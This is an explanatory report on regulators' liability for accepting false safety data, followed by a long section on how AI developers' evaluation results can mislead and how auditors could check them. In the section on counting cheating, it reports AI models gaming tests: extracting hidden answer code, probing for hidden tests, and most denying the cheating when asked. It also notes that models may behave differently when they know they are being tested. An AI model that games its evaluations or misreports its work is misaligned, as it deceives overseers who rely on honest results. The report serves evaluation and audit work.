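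Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988, also on FindLaw), the court allowed a claim against a regulator to proceed. In May 1979 a two-month-old boy, Kevan Berkovitz, took an oral polio vaccine, caught polio from it and became almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety test data that the manufacturer had to submit. The court held that officials had no discretion to do this, because the law allowed a licence only after the data had arrived. The family also alleged that officials had knowingly released a batch that failed the standards, although their agency's policy was to test every batch and stop the bad ones. The court held that this claim could proceed too if the policy left officials no choice. It was deciding only whether the case could continue, and the allegations had not yet been proved.

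Under *Berkovitz*, courts first ask whether the official had a choice or whether a statute, regulation or policy prescribed what to do. If the official had a choice, courts then ask whether it was the kind that involves public policy. The government is immune only if it was.

A regulator that accepts falsified data is in a better position than one that never received any, because it has the documents the law requires and its mistake was to believe them. The *Berkovitz* judges considered a similar claim, that officials had examined the vaccine and wrongly concluded that it met the standards. They left the lower court to determine whether officials applied objective scientific criteria or made policy judgements. An official who overlooks a figure plainly above a fixed limit might therefore expose the government to a claim. One who accepts a complete and plausible file, as the Japanese regulator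 did with the Hamaoka data, probably would not, unless a rule required her to verify its contents.

### An inspector who skips a mandatory check

Suppose a regulation says that an inspector must compare every blowout preventer test report with the original chart before renewing a rig's permit. She renews the permit without looking at the charts, one of which shows a failed test, and a blowout later injures several workers. The regulation left her no choice, so the government would not be immune from the workers' claim. If the regulation said only that she "may" look at the charts, their claim would probably fail.

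It might also fail if she looked at the chart and carelessly missed the problem. In *Bollinger v. United States*, a federal inspector looked at an aircraft engine but did not notice that a screw lacked its locking wire. The Ninth Circuit (2008), a federal appeals court, held that the government was immune, though its decision does not bind later cases. One judge dissented. According to the extract of his opinion in Counsel Stack's *Bollinger v. United States*, the family did not claim that the inspector had skipped the required inspection. The result is odd, because an inspector who glanced at the chart would make the workers on the rig no safer than one who never opened the file.

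A rock crusher at a gravel mine paralysed Ronald Buckler in June 2011, three months after a federal inspection. He sued, alleging that the inspector had failed to watch the crushing, overlooked a hose that had been torn for years, and failed to notice that training records were missing. The Eighth Circuit's *Ronald C. Buckler v. United States of America* (2019) allowed only the claim about the training records, because reviewing them was mandatory. The inspectors' handbook listed many other things that they "shall" do, but its introduction let them use their "sound discretion" to skip them. An agency can thus reduce its liability by giving inspectors such discretion in its handbook.

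Where rules leave inspectors discretion, the government can avoid liability even when many people die. In September 2019, a fire on the dive boat *Conception* killed 34 people sleeping below deck. The US Coast Guard had inspected the boat that February and declared it fit for service. In *Fiedler v. USA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the families' claim because no rule specifically required inspectors to identify the alleged hazards of faulty wiring and plastic bins and chairs. A dissenting judge would have let the case proceed, reasoning that the maritime statute the families sued under contains no exception for discretionary decisions.

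Claimants who overcome immunity still have to prove that the missed check caused the harm. Suppose an inspector skipped the random check in the earlier sampling example, which would have covered 50 records from a set of 500 that included ten false ones. If she would have recognised every forgery she saw, the check had a 65% chance of finding at least one, so it would more likely than not have succeeded. If she would have recognised only half, the chance falls to 40% and the claim probably fails, even though she broke the same rule.

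The act also excludes claims over misrepresentation, which makes it harder for people who have only lost money to recover it. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court used this exclusion to reject the claim of a home buyer who overpaid because of a careless government appraisal. A claim by someone who bought a company's shares because a regulator had certified its plant would probably fail for the same reason.

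### Compensation in France

French courts make no general exception for policy decisions and ask whether the state was at fault. In 2016 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, held the state liable to patients harmed by Mediator, a diabetes drug that could damage heart valves. By 1999 the drug regulator knew enough about the risk that it should have acted, but the drug stayed on sale until 2009. The courts also accepted that the state could owe less than the full loss, because the manufacturer, Servier, had misled the regulator.

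This approach suits cases of falsified data, because a court can find that the regulator was deceived and should still have acted on other evidence. For banking supervision, however, French courts require gross fault, which is much harder to prove, because otherwise the state could have to cover the losses of badly run banks.

### Officials on trial in Italy and China

Officials do not personally pay damages awards, but they can go to prison if convicted of a crime. On 14 August 2018, part of the Morandi motorway bridge in Genoa collapsed and killed 43 people. Autostrade per l'Italia operated the motorway, and its sister company Spea inspected the bridge. The transport ministry was supposed to supervise them.

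After a four-year trial with 284 hearings, a Genoa court convicted 32 of 57 defendants in July 2026. It found all 32 guilty of negligently causing the collapse and of either negligent homicide or road homicide, according to Sanremonews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026). Autostrade's former chief executive, Giovanni Castellucci, received 12 years. IVG's *Sentenza ponte Morandi* (2026) reports that the head of Spea's testing and inspection office and its technical director received ten years each. Mauro Coletta, who had headed the ministry's supervision of motorway operators, received five years. The head of the ministry's local inspection office and a university lecturer who had advised a public committee on a plan to strengthen the bridge each received four years and two months. At least two other ministry officials were not convicted, one of them partly because the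 time limit for prosecution had expired, according to Il Riformista's *Sentenza crollo Ponte Morandi, 32 condanne per 177 anni di carcere*.

Libero Quotidiano's *Ponte Morandi, la sentenza* reports that prosecutors alleged checks on the bridge were fictitious or never took place. They also said inspectors had examined parts of it through binoculars. The defence blamed a hidden construction defect in the stay that failed, and the court's technical experts had found such a defect. The two sides disagreed about whether proper inspections would have revealed it. The convictions are for negligence, so they do not establish that anyone falsified a record. The judges' written reasons are due by 12 January 2027, according to l'Adige's *Ponte Morandi, a gennaio 2027 il deposito delle motivazioni della sentenza*, and the defendants can appeal at least twice.

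The two companies had already left the criminal case through a plea deal worth about €30 million, according to Xinhua's *Former Italian highway company CEO sentenced to 12 years over Morandi bridge* (2026). The Italian state separately paid the victims' families €6.45 million. Ottopagine's *Ponte Morandi, pagati 6,45 milioni alle famiglie delle 43 vittime* describes this as a gesture of solidarity, which does not depend on fault.

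Prosecutors accused the ministry of failing for years to check the bridge directly. In the United States, *Varig* would probably have protected the government from a damages claim over a decision not to check. In Italy, even a lack of staff may not excuse officials. In 2021 a man died in Milan when the corroded railing of a footbridge gave way. A judge convicted the head of the city's bridge unit and two technicians of negligent homicide, although the unit had four people for more than 500 structures. She pointed out that closing the footbridge would have cost nothing, according to Il Giornale's *Passerella sulla Martesana*. The defence has said it will appeal. The city was responsible for the footbridge, so these officials were more like an operator's inspectors than a regulator's.

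China has punished officials together with the private firm whose work they relied on. In August 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin left 173 people dead or missing. The owners had stored large amounts of dangerous chemicals illegally and bribed officials for permits. In November 2016, courts convicted 49 people, including 25 officials and 11 employees of a safety-assessment firm that had issued false certificates for the warehouse. Some of the officials had taken bribes or abused their power, so the case is less useful for judging how to treat officials who merely failed to act.

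Prison is a frightening prospect, but officials usually face it only after people have died. A homicide law poses little threat to an official who accepts a false report about a bridge that doesn't collapse. The threat of prosecution may also discourage officials from writing down their doubts. In the Milan case, the judge cited an email and photographs that a colleague had sent to warn the unit about the handrail. An official who fears prosecution might give such a warning by telephone instead, leaving no written record.

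### How Japan replaced its nuclear regulator

A government can also punish a failed regulator by dismissing its leaders or abolishing it. At the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), a branch of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. That summer two utilities, including Hamaoka's operator, Chubu Electric, said that NISA had told them to bring people to public meetings to ask prepared questions in favour of nuclear energy. The industry minister announced that he would dismiss three senior officials, including the head of NISA.

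A government body that inspected nuclear fuel had copied its manual from the manufacturer's document, including its layout and a mistake in the length of the fuel rods. A newspaper obtained both documents through information requests. An official replied that his staff could not get the necessary data without the manufacturer.

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry, replaced NISA. This removed a conflict of interest by separating the regulator from the industry ministry, but the NRA took most of its first staff from NISA and still relied on documents written by the operators. It accepted Chubu's selected earthquake waves for years because it did not have the contractor's original reports.

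Japan abolished NISA, but in 2022 its Supreme Court ruled that the state owed no damages to people who had sued over the disaster. The judges reasoned that even if the regulator had ordered the operator to build defences based on existing forecasts, the actual tsunami, which was much larger, would probably still have flooded the plant.

The United States had a similar experience with offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the head of the responsible agency resigned, and the government split the agency up so that the people who enforced safety no longer collected oil revenue. The forged blowout preventer chart on Energy Resource Technology's platform dates from a year after the split, and an inspector from the new bureau accepted it as genuine. We can't tell from one forgery whether falsification became rarer.

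### Should regulators pay?

The best argument for immunity is that liability could make regulators too cautious. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that the test data for a new valve are false, and that approving a bad valve would cause 100 million in harm. Another year of tests would cost the public 5 million. Approving the valve now would cause 2 million in harm on average, which is less than the cost of the tests, so approval is the better choice. But a regulator that had to pay for accidents but not for delays would order the tests.

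Liability may also fail to influence regulators. In the United States, a central Treasury fund pays nearly all judgments against federal agencies, so a careless agency bears little of the cost. Taxpayers bear it instead, and under joint and several liability they could also have to pay the share of a bankrupt operator that falsified the data. This also weakens the concern that liability makes regulators too cautious, since an agency that bears little of the cost has little reason to delay approvals to avoid it. Fear of public blame may influence an agency more than liability does.

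Supporters of liability can reply that a passive regulator faces almost no other pressure. A careless certifier can lose clients or its accreditation, but companies cannot choose another nuclear regulator, and inquiries and resignations usually come only after a disaster. A lawsuit can also force an agency to release records it would rather keep private. The legal scholar Sisk objects in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government* that American courts protect agencies even when someone came up with the policy reason afterwards. In *Varig* the agency had actually adopted a policy of spot checks, so Sisk's criticism applies better to an inspector who was just careless and whose lawyers later describe her mistake as a balancing of priorities.

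The rule in *Berkovitz* avoids much of the problem of excessive caution, because an agency can escape liability by doing the check that the law requires. But agencies can avoid binding themselves, as the mine inspectors' handbook shows. A legislature could prevent this by writing a few duties into the statute, such as obtaining source records directly from the laboratory before approving a safety-critical part. It should let inspectors choose the samples, so that companies cannot predict them.

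## How AI developers' evaluation results can mislead

AI developers, unlike the vaccine maker in *Berkovitz*, mostly decide for themselves which safety tests to run, how to run them and what to report in the system card. A system card can therefore mislead readers about what the model can do even if every figure in it is accurate.

A misleading result may come from an honest error, a choice the developer disclosed, undisclosed selection or fabrication. The best-documented cases involve ordinary benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, rather than safety tests. But developers make the same choices in both.

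### The choices behind a score

Suppose a system card reports that a new model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer would delay the release if it solved 50%. The 30% score depends on several choices, each of which can make a dangerous model look safe.

| Choice | What the developer decides | How a dangerous model could seem safe |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which trained variant to test, and with which safeguards | The tested version refuses hacking requests, but users find a way around the refusals |
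| Test set | Which tasks to include | Some tasks reject correct solutions |
| Harness | Which software, tools and settings the model works with | The model cannot keep notes or run code |
| Attempts | How many tries the model gets at each task | The model gets one try, while an attacker can make hundreds |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success | A solution by a forbidden route counts as a failure |
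| Threshold | Which score would make the developer act | The developer sets the threshold after seeing the score |

The number of attempts allowed matters even for a model that does very well. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, solved 99.2% of the tasks in one reverse-engineering test within four attempts at each, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. If the attempts were independent, Astra's average success rate on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 70%, if all the tasks were equally hard for it, to 99.2%, if it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest.

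A vague threshold lets the developer decide what a score means after seeing it. At Brumadinho, investigators allege that engineers lowered the standard so that the dam would pass. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Google DeepMind make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable.

A reader who knows all these choices may still be unable to repeat the test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or settings that outsiders cannot use. The analysis notes that such practices are common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about whether its models' training data included test material.

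### Why a low score can suit the developer

Developers want high scores on most benchmarks because high scores attract customers. But if a model scores high on a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, its developer may have to add safeguards or delay the release, so a low score is more convenient. The developer can get one by making little effort at elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Like heating a reactor cable for 7 days when it needed 24, weak elicitation makes the test too gentle to reveal the problem.

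Suppose a model completes each of several dangerous tasks in 10% of attempts. It will score about 10% with one attempt per task, but about 65% with ten independent attempts. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked can keep trying, so the higher figure is the better guide to the danger. A developer that reports 10% and states that the model had one attempt per task has told the truth, but a hurried reader may still underestimate the danger.

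A developer's results can mislead even when the developer is honest, because people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement at the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of puzzle games. Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, so OpenAI looked for an explanation and found one in the harness. When it turned on two settings that let the model retain its reasoning and compress long conversations, the score tripled. A developer whose model did surprisingly badly on a bioweapons test would have much less incentive to look for a fault in the harness, because a low score on that test is reassuring.

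Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, which makes a reassuring result harder to interpret.

### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that OpenAI struggled with, consists of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore and work out the rules. Humans can solve all of them. The non-profit that runs the benchmark tested Astra in September 2026 and published two headline scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

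According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the visible notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, as OpenAI had done with Sol. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

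| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester who used the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that can score 99.9%. The tester could not have found the problem by raising the effort alone, since even the maximum setting left a gap of 37 points. The amount spent would not have revealed it either, since the 17.5% run cost about $38,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000.

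ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Adapter scores are the better measure of a dangerous capability, because anyone who misuses a model will use whatever features help. ARC Prize disclosed its choice of conditions by labelling both and publishing all twelve scores.

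The figures became misleading when other people repeated them. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges that its own launch coverage did the same. That comparison makes Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but in the Standard harness it was about eight times. The mistake seems to have been honest, and it shows how easily news coverage can omit the conditions behind a score.

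### How to count cheating

Testers also have to decide what to do when a model gets the right answer by breaking the rules. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure Sol's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

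METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

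| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

As a simpler example, suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. It scores 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success, and 57% (40 of 70) if the tester discards the tasks the model cheated on. METR's figures differ far more because Sol cheated on several of the longest tasks, which largely determine the time horizon.

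METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a model can do the assigned work. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same rule can hide a skill that an attacker could use, because a model that breaks into its test environment gets a lower score. But counting cheating as success would also be wrong, because a model that copies an answer has not shown that it could work it out.

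METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement and published them all, so this was again a disclosed choice. It would have been undisclosed selection if a developer had calculated all three and reported only 11.3 hours without explaining the rule. METR still concluded that Sol's ability to improve AI did not reach the level OpenAI considers critical. It based this conclusion partly on OpenAI's own results from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

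Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. The institute used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of each attempt, and warns that this monitor may have missed some. Missed cheating counts as legitimate success, so even a tester who marks detected cheating as failure will overstate how much a model can do within the rules.

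Models cheat at such different rates that the scoring rule can change their ranking. The security company Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its score in 0.8% of cases across 25 test scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

A developer can choose a sensible harness and scoring rule and still get a misleading score if the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark built from past changes to real software projects. A model has to write code that passes hidden tests without breaking anything else. OpenAI began recommending it in February 2026, when it abandoned an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the older benchmark as increasingly contaminated,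 meaning that models had seen test material during training.

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and stopped recommending it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

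Most of the faults lower a model's score. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, such as a particular way of writing the code, and some instructions mislead the model, so it can write working code and still fail. Other tests check too little, so incomplete code passes. The engineers considered inadequate testing the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

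The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is suspiciously high for a test with so many broken tasks. A model that passes 80.3% fails only 19.7%, so if 27.4% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little explain only about 4.1 points of this. The model apparently passed the remaining 3.6%, or about 26 tasks, despite instructions or tests that made passing harder.

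The model may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the coding benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

An independent check is useful because a developer might have its own reasons to discredit a benchmark, such as a rival's better score. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks could not be solved as written. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate but probably consistent with it, because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two counts are about 23% and 25%.

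This case was an error, and the company that had recommended the benchmark was open about it. It still matters for safety because OpenAI uses such results to decide whether a model is safe to release. If tests reject working code, the model looks less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

The case closest to falsification concerns Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025. One of them, Maverick, went straight to second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by a company then named LMArena and now Arena. Anyone can enter a question there, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores, *S*, from which one can calculate the probability that people will prefer model A to model B:

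*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S*(B) − *S*(A))/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

The model that came second was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, as Meta disclosed in fine print, according to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database. The public could not download this version. By 12 April the version Meta had released stood in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), though the outlet cautioned that the differences between scores are often marginal.

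In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. But heise online found no notice that the freely available model would get different results.

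The entry resembles Arconic's fire certificate for the wrong panel, except that Meta disclosed the substitution, though poorly, in the fine print. It is hard to prove that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later made a more serious claim, telling the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He added that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. For example, if one variant scored 90 in coding and 70 in mathematics, and another scored 70 and 90, a company could report 90 for both even though neither variant achieved both scores.

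If Meta's staff did this knowingly and without telling readers, it was falsification. But LeCun was leaving to start his own company, and his remarks are one executive's account, not an investigation's findings. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, had denied in 2025 that the company trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks. His denial does not contradict LeCun, because it answers a different accusation.

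### How many variants did Meta test?

Meta also tested many variants on the leaderboard before the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, and another 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. The operator let companies test variants privately and published only the score of the model each company released. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

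As with the simulated earthquake waves at Hamaoka, choosing the best of many variants raises the score through luck, even if the variants are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked in between. If that is a 95% margin, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

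The paper's simulations suggest a larger gain, but the figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how different the variants are assumed to be. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that this gain disappears as new users vote on the released model.

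As Arena says, new votes remove the luck from a variant's score, provided the company releases the variant it tested, which Meta did not do with Maverick. Real differences between variants remain, and Arena considers them an advantage because testing helps companies find the version people like best. That is reasonable for a leaderboard that measures what people like, but a reader may take the score as a sign of general ability. Willison objected that Arena's first reply to the paper ignored the main point, which is that companies can hide their other scores.

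Meta did not disclose that it had chosen among its variants, but the leaderboard's rules allowed it to do so. Arena says it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, so readers could have known that such tests took place, though not that Meta had run 27 of them. After the paper appeared, Arena planned that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by limiting the number of private variants and permanently publishing every score.

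### No proven case of fabrication

As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or independent investigation appears to have established that an AI developer fabricated safety evaluation results. The nearest thing to such a finding is one witness's accusation, which concerns whether a model had to undergo a safety review, not what any test found. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, reportedly testified that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

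The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that developers have been honest. Japan's nuclear regulator reviewed Chubu Electric's documents for years without noticing the selection, and outsiders see far less of an AI developer's records. A developer that wants a reassuring result also has little need to make one up, because it can test the model in a poor harness, allow only one attempt per task and accurately report the low score.

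## Auditing AI evaluation results

Auditors can't tell from a system card whether the developer used a poor test harness, or ran a test eight times and reported only the lowest score. They need the complete test records and preferably a way to rerun the test. Both are technically easier to provide for an AI model than for a reactor cable or an offshore rig. But unless a law requires an audit, the developer decides who gets access, what they can examine and for how long.

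### From the score to the transcripts

The software that runs a test on a model, called the harness, can save a transcript of every attempt, with the prompt, the model's reasoning, the commands it ran, its answer and the score. A complete log also records the model version, the settings and the time of each run. An auditor can use the log to recalculate the overall result and check it against the published figure.

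The auditor also has to check whether the scores are right, because developers often use another AI model to grade the answers. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave unsafe answers to 20 of 1,000 prompts. The auditor picks 150 at random from the 980 answers the grader marked safe and finds that three are unsafe. At that rate, the grader missed about 20 unsafe answers, and the true share is about 4% instead of 2%. Because this estimate is based on only three errors, the grader could plausibly have missed anywhere from 4 to 56 unsafe answers.

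As with paper records, the auditor should pick the transcripts herself. Even a random sample can easily miss a rare fault. By the detection formula, 150 transcripts drawn at random from the 980 would miss a single falsified one 85% of the time.

AI agents can read every transcript, but they make mistakes. Three outside researchers examined OpenAI's records after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One researcher wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An auditor who relies on agents therefore has to check a random sample of their work.

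None of this reveals a run that the developer left out of the log. At Hamaoka, the contractor's reports contained notes on how staff had selected the earthquake waves. An AI developer usually runs its own tests, so no contractor holds a second record. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest compute accounting, which means checking whether a company's use of computing power matches what it says it did, though they consider this technically difficult. It is also better suited to finding a hidden training run than a hidden test, because an extra test of 1,000 prompts uses very little computing power.

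### Rerunning the test

An auditor can run a copy of an AI model thousands of times without changing it, whereas a fire test destroys the panel being tested. The auditor can also change one condition at a time, which is rarely possible with a dam or an oil well.

Suppose the auditor writes 200 prompts comparable to the developer's 1,000, and the model gives 12 unsafe answers. That is 6%, compared with the 2% that the developer reported. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, she can use a two-proportion test. She first combines the two sets, which gives 32 unsafe answers to 1,200 prompts, or 0.0267. She then divides the gap by its standard error:

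*z* = (0.06 − 0.02) / √(0.0267 × 0.9733 × (1/1,000 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.2

If the model's true rate were the same on both sets, a gap this large would arise about once in 700 comparisons. An exact calculation, which is more reliable for such small counts, gives about once in 300, so chance is still a poor explanation.

The test assumes that the answers are independent, which often isn't true. If each set consisted of groups of ten rewordings of the same request, the answers within a group would tend to agree. If the correlation within groups were 0.3, the standard error would nearly double and *z* would fall to about 1.7. Chance would then produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

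Even a convincing *z* shows only that the two results differ. The auditor's prompts may be harder or her grader stricter. The developer may have tested the model with a safety filter that she did not have, or updated the model since. It may also have left out bad results. Any of these could produce the same *z* of 3.2.

To find the cause, the auditor can rerun the developer's own 1,000 prompts on the same model version, with the same harness and grader. If she gets about 20 unsafe answers, the developer's figure was correct for its prompts, and the gap comes from her prompts or her grading. If she gets about 60, she should compare the new transcripts with the old ones. The developer could hardly have got its figure by repeating an honest test until it was lucky, because with a true rate of 6%, a run of 1,000 prompts would produce 20 or fewer unsafe answers only about once in a billion times.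 The developer must have used a different version, different settings or a different grader, or its record is false.

A retest on the same harness also repeats the harness's weaknesses, so the auditor needs a second test with stronger elicitation to find out how dangerous the model is.

The auditor may not know which model she is testing. Developers keep the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, secret. Most evaluators send prompts over the internet and can't see which version answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature of a model's answers, so that auditors can check whether the audited model is the one the public uses. Even if it is, the developer may change a filter or add a tool the next week, and the audit will then no longer describe the system in use.

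Test questions can also leak, because a developer that receives an auditor's prompts on its computers could save them and train the next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on such prompts without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also include distinctive marker text, known as canary data, in their prompts and later check whether a new model has learned it. Running the test inside a sealed part of a chip can prevent each side from seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

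### Surprise checks and insiders

An auditor can check a public AI product without warning the developer by opening an ordinary account and mixing test prompts with other questions. This would show whether the public version behaves like the one she audited. It wouldn't help with models that the developer uses only internally, because she needs the developer's permission to access those.

An auditor can warn a developer of a retest with little harm if the developer has already locked the model version, because it then can't swap the model as a contractor can swap a net. Warning of a records check is riskier because the developer could rewrite data, as Chubu Electric did, so the auditor should copy the logs before asking questions.

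Employees may know about runs that never reached the log. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals may deter tips even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR's evaluators as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

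### Registering tests and committing to logs

A developer can hide selective reporting only if outsiders don't know how many tests it ran. It could show that it had hidden nothing by registering every test in advance with an outside body, including the model version, prompts, harness, number of attempts, grading rule and threshold. If the register listed eight tests and the system card reported one, any reader could ask about the other seven. Registering the threshold would also stop the developer from deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the score. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their own methods too, since they can be tempted to fit their criteria to the results.

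A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep a record private now and prove later that it has not altered it. The developer puts the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters, and publishes only the fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. When an auditor later receives the file, she calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If the file is short, the developer has to add a long random string before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could work out a committed score by calculating the fingerprint of every number from 0 to 100.

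A log can chain such fingerprints together, with each entry including the fingerprint of the one before. If the developer publishes the latest fingerprint every evening, it can't delete Tuesday's failed run on Friday without breaking the chain. The developer can also publish a fingerprint of the model's weights. An auditor working on the company's premises could then confirm that she was testing the right file without the weights leaving the building.

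A fingerprint proves that a file has not changed since the developer published it, but not that the file was true. The invented blowout preventer chart would have had a valid fingerprint. A chain of fingerprints also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because staff could run a test on a computer that doesn't write to it. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't show that the public receives the same model with the same filters.

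The developer could also rehearse in private and register only the tests it expects to pass. To prevent this, the auditor could choose the prompts after the developer commits to a model version, much as a regulator could have chosen the random numbers for the waves at Hamaoka. Rehearsal would then help only if the developer could guess what kind of prompts the auditor would choose.

### Four levels of assurance

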